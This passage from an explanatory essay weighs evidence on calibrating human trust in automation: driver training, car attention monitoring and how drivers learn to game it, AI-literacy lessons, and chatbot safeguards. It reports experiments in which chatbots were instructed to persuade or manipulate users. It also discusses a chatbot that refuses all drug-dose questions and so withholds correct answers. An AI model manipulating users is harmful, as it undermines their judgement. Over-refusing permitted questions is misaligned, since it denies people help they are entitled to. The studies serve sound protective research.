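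Software updates can make training outdated. Casner and Hutchins partly anticipate this by including in their list the fact that an update can change how a car behaves. A lesson about the exact speed at which a function disengages may soon be wrong, while one about dirty sensors should last for years. Drivers would still need someone to tell them what each update changed.

A harder problem is that knowing about inattention does not prevent it. "We're terrible at paying attention — and we think we're awesome at it," Casner says in Axios' *Drivers don't understand their cars' automated technology* (2019). He and Hutchins concede that reminding drivers of this has not worked well. AAA's *Trust but Verify* describes 30 drivers whose attention tended to drop after weeks of using driver assistance. They also used it more when the highway was less demanding, which suggests they had some good judgement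 about when to rely on it. The study did not test training, so it cannot show whether a course would have slowed the decline in attention.

Training may help more with decisions that drivers make while still alert. A driver who has learned that the system works poorly around roadworks can switch it off before reaching them, rather than having to notice a failure at the last moment.

### Practising before the first drive

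Ebnali, Lamb and Fathi (2020), in *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars*, tested whether an hour's preparation helps. Their simulated car was more capable than one with partial automation. It let people look away from the road and gave them ten seconds' notice before they had to take over.

The 84 participants came from three colleges, had an average age of 24 and knew little or nothing about such cars. The researchers randomly assigned 21 people to each of four groups. One group had no tour, and another watched a video with written explanations. The other two received the same material in virtual reality (VR), where they also practised taking over, one group with a gamepad and the other with a steering wheel and pedals.

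Everyone then completed three blocks of simulated driving while watching a nature documentary. Once in each block, the car prompted them to take over because there was an obstacle in the lane.

| | No tour | Video | VR with gamepad | VR with wheel and pedals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a knowledge test before driving | 32% | 46% | 63% | 66% |
| Time to take control at the first blocked lane | 4.6 seconds | 3.7 seconds | 2.9 seconds | 2.8 seconds |

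At 60 mph, a car travels about 48 metres in the 1.8 seconds that separated the first and last groups. Only the group that had practised with a wheel and pedals also steered more steadily after the first takeover. By the second blocked lane, the groups no longer differed reliably in how fast they took over. People without a tour had caught up by experiencing a takeover, much as the Berlin students caught up after one missed alarm. The tour therefore helped mainly with the first emergency.

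The tours also raised trust. After the first block, average trust was 3.7 in the group without a tour and 4.1 in the video group. By the third block, these averages had risen to 5.2 and 5.4. Trust was steadier throughout in the VR groups, and by the end the four groups did not differ reliably. Ebnali and colleagues count higher trust as a benefit, and here it was probably justified because the car always asked for help in time.

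For the same reason, the experiment cannot show whether people learned to detect errors. They had to respond to a request, and the car always made one. A person who had learned to wait for the request would do well in this simulator but could be in danger in a car with partial driving automation, where the driver has to notice the problem without being prompted.

Participants drove soon after the tour, and nobody tested them again weeks later. The statistical test for the first blocked lane appears to use data from about 72 of the 84 participants, although the paper mentions missing data for only three. A dealer would also have to consider side effects, since 43% of the people who used the wheel and pedals in VR reported moderate or severe disorientation.

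### Wariness and discrimination

AI literacy means the knowledge and skills people need to use AI systems and judge their output. A lesson in AI literacy could make people warier in general, so that they follow less advice of every kind, or it could improve their discrimination, so that they reject wrong advice while still accepting right advice. As with Users A and B, telling these effects apart requires measuring separately how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

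In this invented example, a chatbot again gets 80 of 100 two-choice questions right.

| | Before the lesson | Warier | Better at discriminating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Follows wrong advice | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Final answers that are right | 72 | 60 | 76 |

Both lessons reduce the wrong answers the person accepts from 12 to 8. They would therefore look equally successful in a study that tested only wrong advice, even though the warier person ends up with fewer right answers than before the lesson.

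### A warning about persuasion

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, a September 2026 preprint, Orchinik and Rand tested a warning that takes seconds to read. It said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. Across two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed a political topic with a model instructed to change their minds, and only some of them saw the warning first.

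The warning reduced the change in people's views by an average of 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). The absolute effect was modest. Without a warning, people moved an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the warning reduced this by about 2 points, or about a quarter. The two proportions differ because the researchers averaged the percentages and the points separately, and people moved much further on some topics than on others. "About half" is therefore a fair summary of the typical proportional effect, but not of the total reduction in points.

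General trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval includes a fall of up to 2.4 points, so a large loss of trust is unlikely. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning worked against persuasion in particular.

The experiments are good evidence that a warning makes people harder to persuade, at least for the length of one conversation. They do not establish that people became better at judging what the model told them. The model always tried to persuade them, so the experiments could not show whether the warning would also have made them resist a balanced and accurate answer. Many of the topics, such as the value of traditional family ties, also have no agreed right answer. In the second experiment, some people also learned which way the model would argue, and this made no detectable difference.

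### Playing the part of a language model

A longer lesson had a similar effect. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) designed a game of about 15 minutes in which people play a language model in training. They predict the next word of a text, imitate example answers, and choose which of two replies would earn the higher reward. The game also shows how a model can learn stereotypes and emotional appeals.

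The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to the game or to a video about the history of AI. Each person then dealt with a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money for no stated cause, or steered them towards a featured hotel, though nobody spent real money.

People who had played the game had 42% lower odds of complying with the chatbot, which means a smaller percentage drop in probability. In the group that watched the video, 32% gave money for no stated cause. If the average effect applied there, the game would have reduced this to about 22%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 65% lower odds.

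Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game may make people resist legitimate persuasion as well as manipulation. They also see signs of discernment. Among the people who paid, players gave more to the charity than those who had watched the video ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot without a cause ($43 against $61). But these averages exclude everyone who refused to pay, and the money was imaginary. Players also rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful, so they did not simply distrust it, but this does not show that they chose better hotels.

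The game raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, but those ratings did not predict who resisted persuasion. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts after the game and the video, so it is unclear why the game worked. Playing a game is more engaging than watching a video, so its content may not fully explain the effect.

### Analysts and AI-generated images

Images are a clearer test because the researchers know which are real. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) trained 32 analysts who worked for the US government. An expert spent half an hour showing them signs of AI generation, such as waxy skin, impossible shadows and objects that could not function. The analysts judged 40 images before the session and 40 afterwards, and about half of the images were real.

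The paper reports that training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points overall and by 14 points on real images. Its own table of results implies smaller gains. Half of the analysts saw image set A before training and set B afterwards, and the other half saw them in the opposite order. The first half gained 1 point and the second half gained 10. The reported 9 points is the difference between those gains, which mostly reflects set A being easier. Comparing each set with itself before and after training gives these approximate averages:

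| Correct judgements | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 70% | 76% |
| Real images | 64% | 67% |
| AI-generated images | 78% | 86% |

The main conclusion still holds after this correction. The analysts became better at spotting AI-generated images, and there is no sign that they became worse at recognising real ones. The paper's separate analysis using d′, the detection score from the study of airport screeners, also showed that they became better at telling real images from fake ones (d′ rose by 0.36), without a significant shift towards calling images fake. This result is consistent with the corrected figures, which contradict the claim that most of the improvement came from real images.

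The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The test came straight after the lesson, so it did not measure whether the gain lasted. The images came from generators available by 2024, and newer ones may not make the same mistakes, just as a software update can make a driving lesson out of date.

It is also uncertain how well the result applies to everyday users. The analysts took the course as part of a professional research project, and an expert taught them. But their jobs had not made them unusually good at the task. Members of the public had scored about 75% on the larger collection the images came from. Analysts with no experience of digital forensics gained the most, about 9 points, compared with 2 points for those with more than a year's experience. Each group had only about ten people, so this is only weak evidence that beginners benefit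 most.

### Weak, fading and adverse results

Other training has made people more suspicious of real images. Kamali and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which training improved the detection of AI-generated faces by nearly 20 percentage points but reduced accuracy on real faces by 5 points. This is a clear gain in a test with equal numbers of real and fake faces, but it looks worse if fakes are rare. Among 1,000 images of which 10 are fake, a trained person would catch about 2 more fakes but wrongly doubt about 50 more real images.

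Some simpler methods have not reliably worked. Bray and colleagues found no significant improvement from written checklists of visual clues without examples or feedback. Research reviewed by Fan and colleagues found that labelling a message as AI-generated does not reliably make it less persuasive. The warning tested by Orchinik and Rand may have worked better because it told people that the system might have a motive. Searching online to evaluate false news can sometimes make people more likely to believe it, as Aslett and colleagues found in 2024.

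There is little evidence about how long the effects of AI lessons last. The trials of the persuasion warning, the role-playing game and the analysts' training all measured effects in the same session. The closest comparison is Guess and colleagues' 2020 study of Facebook's tips for spotting false news. The tips improved Americans' ability to tell false headlines from mainstream ones by 26.5%, but did not help people in a part of India where few used social media. Kamali and colleagues say the gain did not persist, but the original paper reports that it was still measurable in the United States several weeks later.

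Knowing more about AI can also come with overconfidence. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use an AI system to solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. People overestimated their scores by about four points, and those with higher AI literacy judged their performance less accurately. This is a correlation, so it does not show that teaching people about AI causes overconfidence. But people who believe they have caught the system's errors have little reason to check again, so a course that raises confidence faster than skill could leave them worse off.

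## Safeguards that do not depend on training

Training is meant to improve users' judgement. Manufacturers can instead design products so that poor judgement does less harm, and regulators can require them to. For example, automatic emergency braking can stop a car whose driver trusts it too much. Ford lets drivers use BlueCruise, its partial driving automation, hands-free only on highways it has approved and mapped, so a driver who overestimates the system cannot use it hands-free on a country lane.

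These measures reduce the need for calibrated trust but do not remove it, because the driver still has to notice what the car misses. Many cars therefore also check whether the driver is paying attention.

### How a car monitors its driver

The simpler method uses a sensor that measures turning force on the steering wheel. If it detects none for a while, the car prompts the driver to hold the wheel. The sensor cannot detect where the driver is looking, and it can miss a hand resting still. A camera aimed at the driver's face gives more direct evidence, because software can estimate where the head and eyes are pointing.

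BlueCruise uses a camera on top of the steering column. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents but cannot make rules, examined the system after two fatal crashes. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026), the warnings escalate like this:

| Time spent looking away from the road | Response |
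|---|---|
| 5 seconds | A message on the instrument display, with a chime unless the driver is already looking at that display |
| 8 seconds | A message and a chime, if the first warning was silent |
| Longer | A continuous sound and a warning the driver can feel |
| Still no response | Braking to about 6 mph, or to a stop if the lane lines are not visible |

Some cars finish with a lockout, which stops the driver from using the system again during that trip. IIHS made this a requirement when it began rating safeguards, and its *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) sets out the timing. The car should give two kinds of warning, such as a sound and a message, within 10 seconds of the driver disengaging. Before 20 seconds, it should add a third kind or start to slow down. It should be slowing by 35 seconds at the latest, and it should also call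 for help and lock the driver out. These limits are not especially strict, since a car at 60 mph travels 880 feet (268 metres) in 10 seconds.

IIHS tested 14 systems. It rated one acceptable (Teammate, on the Lexus LS), two marginal and 11 poor.

| Area tested | Systems that met every requirement, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Detecting where the driver is looking and what their hands are doing | 0 |
| Warning the driver in time | 4 |
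| Slowing down, calling for help and locking the driver out | 1 |
| Requiring seat belts, emergency braking and lane departure prevention | 3 |
| Staying on when the driver steers within the lane | 11 |

Manufacturers can change these systems through software updates, so the results apply only to the versions tested.

### How drivers adapt to warnings

People can learn to satisfy the monitoring without paying more attention. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes 14 people new to partial driving automation who each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, the car's Autopilot relied on the steering sensor alone. In about 12,000 miles with the system on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, roughly one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel. Only 72 warnings escalated,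 and 16 of those led to a lockout, 12 for the same driver.

Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of escalations fell by 64%, but the rate of initial warnings rose by 26%. Around the time of each warning, drivers also looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before they had to respond. A manufacturer that counted only escalations would wrongly conclude that its customers were becoming more attentive.

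A second study in the same release followed 29 people who drove a Volvo with partial driving automation for four weeks. The software changed during the research, so IIHS compared three groups. Drivers in all three did other things, such as eating or using a phone, more often with the system on than off. Those with the updated warnings were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system. They also drove more on highways, so the comparison cannot show whether the new warnings helped.

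### The BlueCruise crashes

The crashes that the NTSB investigated happened at night in February and March 2024 and killed three people. In each, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary car at more than 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked before impact.

In San Antonio, the driver was probably following directions on the car's screen. In the last five seconds, he looked at it three times, for 1 to 1.6 seconds each time, and glanced at the road in between for 0.4 seconds or less. A 0.2-second glance at the road was enough to restart the five-second timer, so the system classed him as attentive even though he spent four of those five seconds looking at the screen.

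He had also received two warnings, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, but the first long glance it counts must have begun before those 30 seconds, so the total fits the last 34 to 37 seconds better.

Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, has a stricter test. To get a top rating, a car must detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds in any 30, and the count resets only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds. A car that met this standard might have given the driver in San Antonio another warning, unless he had looked at the road for two seconds between the two warnings he received.

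In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired by alcohol, which the system was not designed to detect, and was driving at about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The camera recorded her facing forward with her eyes open, holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put another driver in the same position with a phone, the system consistently classed looking at the phone as looking through the windscreen.

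IIHS had already tested the Mach-E, and its *Partial automation safeguards* rates BlueCruise poor overall but gives it the top rating for its warnings. None of the 14 systems scored higher for monitoring. However, the published description of those tests covers a driver who keeps looking away from the road, not one who keeps glancing back at it, so a good score doesn't guarantee that a system will detect the second kind of inattention.

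Above 65 mph, the cars' cruise control was also designed not to slow down for stationary vehicles, because Ford was concerned that it would mistake signs or bridges for stopped cars and brake for no reason. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this limit, so even a driver who had studied the manual might not have known about it. The NTSB says, however, that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in either crash.

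Better emergency braking would help regardless of what the driver knows. A new federal standard requires cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds of up to 62 mph. The NTSB calculates that a car traveling at 74 mph that began braking at the same distance would hit the vehicle at about 39 mph, which would cut the risk of a serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

In March 2026, the United States still had no federal performance standard for driver monitoring. The NTSB recommended requiring systems that count repeated short glances and tell a phone from the road. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to limit speeding. Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations, according to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*. The European Union has required distraction warnings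 in new models since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026.

### Letting the driver steer

Manufacturers can allow shared steering, in which lane centring stays on while the driver steers. This gives the driver more to do instead of detecting inattention. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) surveyed 1,260 regular users of systems from Ford and Nissan, which allowed shared steering, and from General Motors and Tesla, which did not.

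The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's position and chose what they would do. On a clear road, the two groups were about equally willing to keep their hands off the wheel. When the car was about to pass a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line, owners of systems with shared steering were 40% less likely than the other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. When the pickup was weaving, they were 48% less likely.

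Most owners believed that their system allowed shared steering, whether it did or not. If the design caused the difference in their answers, it did so without their understanding it, as a safeguard for untrained users should. Other differences between the brands or their buyers could explain the result, as in IIHS's earlier survey of owners. Hands-free driving probably doesn't explain it, because each group included one hands-free system and one that required hands on the wheel.

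A shared steering system that yields more easily to the driver keeps the car less precisely in the centre of its lane, but the NTSB cites research suggesting that this imprecision itself discourages overreliance.

### Whether partial driving automation prevents crashes

There is little evidence that partial driving automation prevents many more crashes than inattention causes. If it did, safeguards would matter less. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) compared Nissan Rogues with partial driving automation to Rogues with only emergency braking or lane departure prevention.

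| Crash rate with partial driving automation | Motorways and similar roads | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crashes | 26% lower | 43% lower |
| Lane departure crashes | 25% lower | 31% lower |

The system should have helped most on motorways, where people use it, and very little on slow roads. The opposite pattern suggests that something else about the cars or their drivers was responsible. Better headlights are one possible explanation, since the cars with partial driving automation were more likely to have them and lane departure crashes on motorways were 43% lower in the dark. BMWs with partial driving automation had no significant advantage over those with lane departure prevention alone.

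A larger study of newer cars found a similar result. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), from a partnership between carmakers and the US government, examined single-vehicle crashes in which a car left the road. Cars with lane warnings and lane keeping had 5.3% fewer of these crashes than cars with no lane systems (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 7.4%). Cars that also had lane centring, the continuous steering used in partial driving automation, had 4.4% fewer (1.3% to 7.4%). For crashes with moderate or worse injuries, the reductions were 9.2% and 10.6%. The intervals overlap heavily, so lane centring had no clear added benefit. Emergency braking reduced the crashes it was designed to prevent by 49%.

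These studies recorded which systems a car had, not whether they were on. The reduction they can detect is roughly

observed reduction = u·b

where u is the share of the relevant driving done with the system on and b is the reduction in risk while it is on. If people used lane centring for 5% of that driving and it halved their risk, crashes would fall by only 2.5%, probably too little for the PARTS study to distinguish from zero. A similar increase in risk would be equally hard to detect.

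Official crash reports cannot fill this gap. US manufacturers must report serious crashes that happen while partial driving automation is in use or shortly afterwards, but many have no reliable way of finding out about them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum. Tesla accounts for about 85% of all reports, partly because its cars transmit crash data automatically. Comparing manufacturers by these counts would therefore penalise the company that collects the most information.

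In 2024, IIHS president David Harkey compared partial driving automation to power windows and heated seats (IIHS, 2024). The institute's officials sounded less consistent in 2026. Jessica Jermakian, who leads its vehicle research, said of adaptive cruise control and lane centring, "We don't see a benefit from that type of technology" (Motor1, *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*). But Harkey told WTOP (2026) that partial driving automation "can also have a positive safety benefit", though he worried that it might encourage distraction. The statements are compatible if Harkey was describing what the systems could do and Jermakian was describing what crash data show. The WTOP article cites no new data to justify a more favourable conclusion.

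### Safeguards in chatbots

A chatbot cannot easily tell whether its user is paying attention, so its safeguards mostly work through its answers. One safeguard is to express uncertainty. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a simulated AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers themselves. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

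Phrases that express uncertainty help only if they appear mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues achieved this by matching the wording to the model's confidence. If a chatbot hedged every answer, users might soon stop noticing the phrases.

Sources let users check an answer against something outside the chatbot. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested 308 people. Explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers, but they relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot provided sources. However, opening and reading sources takes time, and most people don't regularly check chatbots' answers.

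A product can also make users think before they see its advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in 2021 with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide for themselves first, some had to wait for the advice, and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, and they helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so a company that adds such a step to its chatbot may lose customers to a competitor whose chatbot answers immediately.

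Finally, a chatbot can decline to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of its older models on short, difficult factual questions:

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |

The more cautious model gave about a third as many wrong answers and almost as many right ones. This protects even people who trust every answer. But users get no answer to half their questions and may turn to a less cautious chatbot. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from declining to answer.

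Refusing to answer because a topic is dangerous is different from declining because the answer is uncertain. A chatbot that refused all questions about drug doses would prevent some harmful errors, but it would also withhold correct answers from a nurse who could have checked them.

### How the law treats organisations and individuals

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives organisations duties that resemble an airline's. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can do so effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that deploy these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties do not yet apply.

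Article 3 excludes anyone who uses an AI system for a personal, non-professional activity from the definition of a deployer. A hospital that used AI to sort emergency patients would be a deployer, so it would have to assign trained staff to oversee the system. A person at home who asks a chatbot whether chest pain is an emergency has no such duty, and nobody else has to oversee the answer. Similarly, the 2024 version of Article 4 required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff, and others operating AI on their behalf, had enough AI literacy, but it did not require them to teach their customers.

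The exemption is reasonable, because people should not be fined for asking a chatbot about a rash without taking a course. But it means that private users depend on the duties of providers. Those duties are strictest for high-risk systems, a category based mainly on intended use, so a general chatbot does not become high-risk merely because someone asks it a medical question. Driver assistance falls mostly under separate vehicle rules, which require distraction warnings, for example.

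Rules on minors put more responsibility on the company. A California law in force since January 2026 covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI and take measures against sexually explicit content. During continuing conversations, it must also remind the minor at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

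The reminder resembles a car's attention warning, but the interval is so long that a teenager who chats for half an hour at a time might never see it. The law also does little about wrong answers to homework or health questions, because it mainly covers companionship, self-harm and sexual content.

### What safeguards cost users

Monitoring intrudes on privacy, especially when a camera points at someone's face. In the cars the NTSB examined, the monitoring unit stored data only if something like a crash or sudden braking occurred while BlueCruise was on. Drivers also had to agree to share data with Ford before they could first use BlueCruise, although owners could later opt out and keep the system. A car can detect where its driver is looking without sending the pictures to the manufacturer or anyone else. But crashes are harder to investigate without recorded data, and the NTSB wants cars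 to record and transmit more. Protecting minors can also reduce privacy, since a company may have to collect personal information to find out who is under 18.

Safeguards can also encourage the reliance they are meant to limit. A driver who expects a warning after five seconds may feel safe looking away for four. If a safeguard halved the danger of each lapse but drivers lapsed twice as often, the total danger would stay the same. The Tesla study shows that drivers adapt in this way, but it had no comparison group without warnings, so it cannot show that the warnings made drivers less safe. The 49% reduction in crashes with emergency braking is encouraging because it already includes the effect of any extra risks that drivers took.

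Restrictions also burden people who don't need them. In the IIHS study of Tesla drivers, about half of the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Many of those drivers may have been watching the road. Like operators with a badly set alarm, they had reason to treat the warning as a nuisance to silence. A more accurate sensor would reduce this burden and make the remaining warnings more believable.
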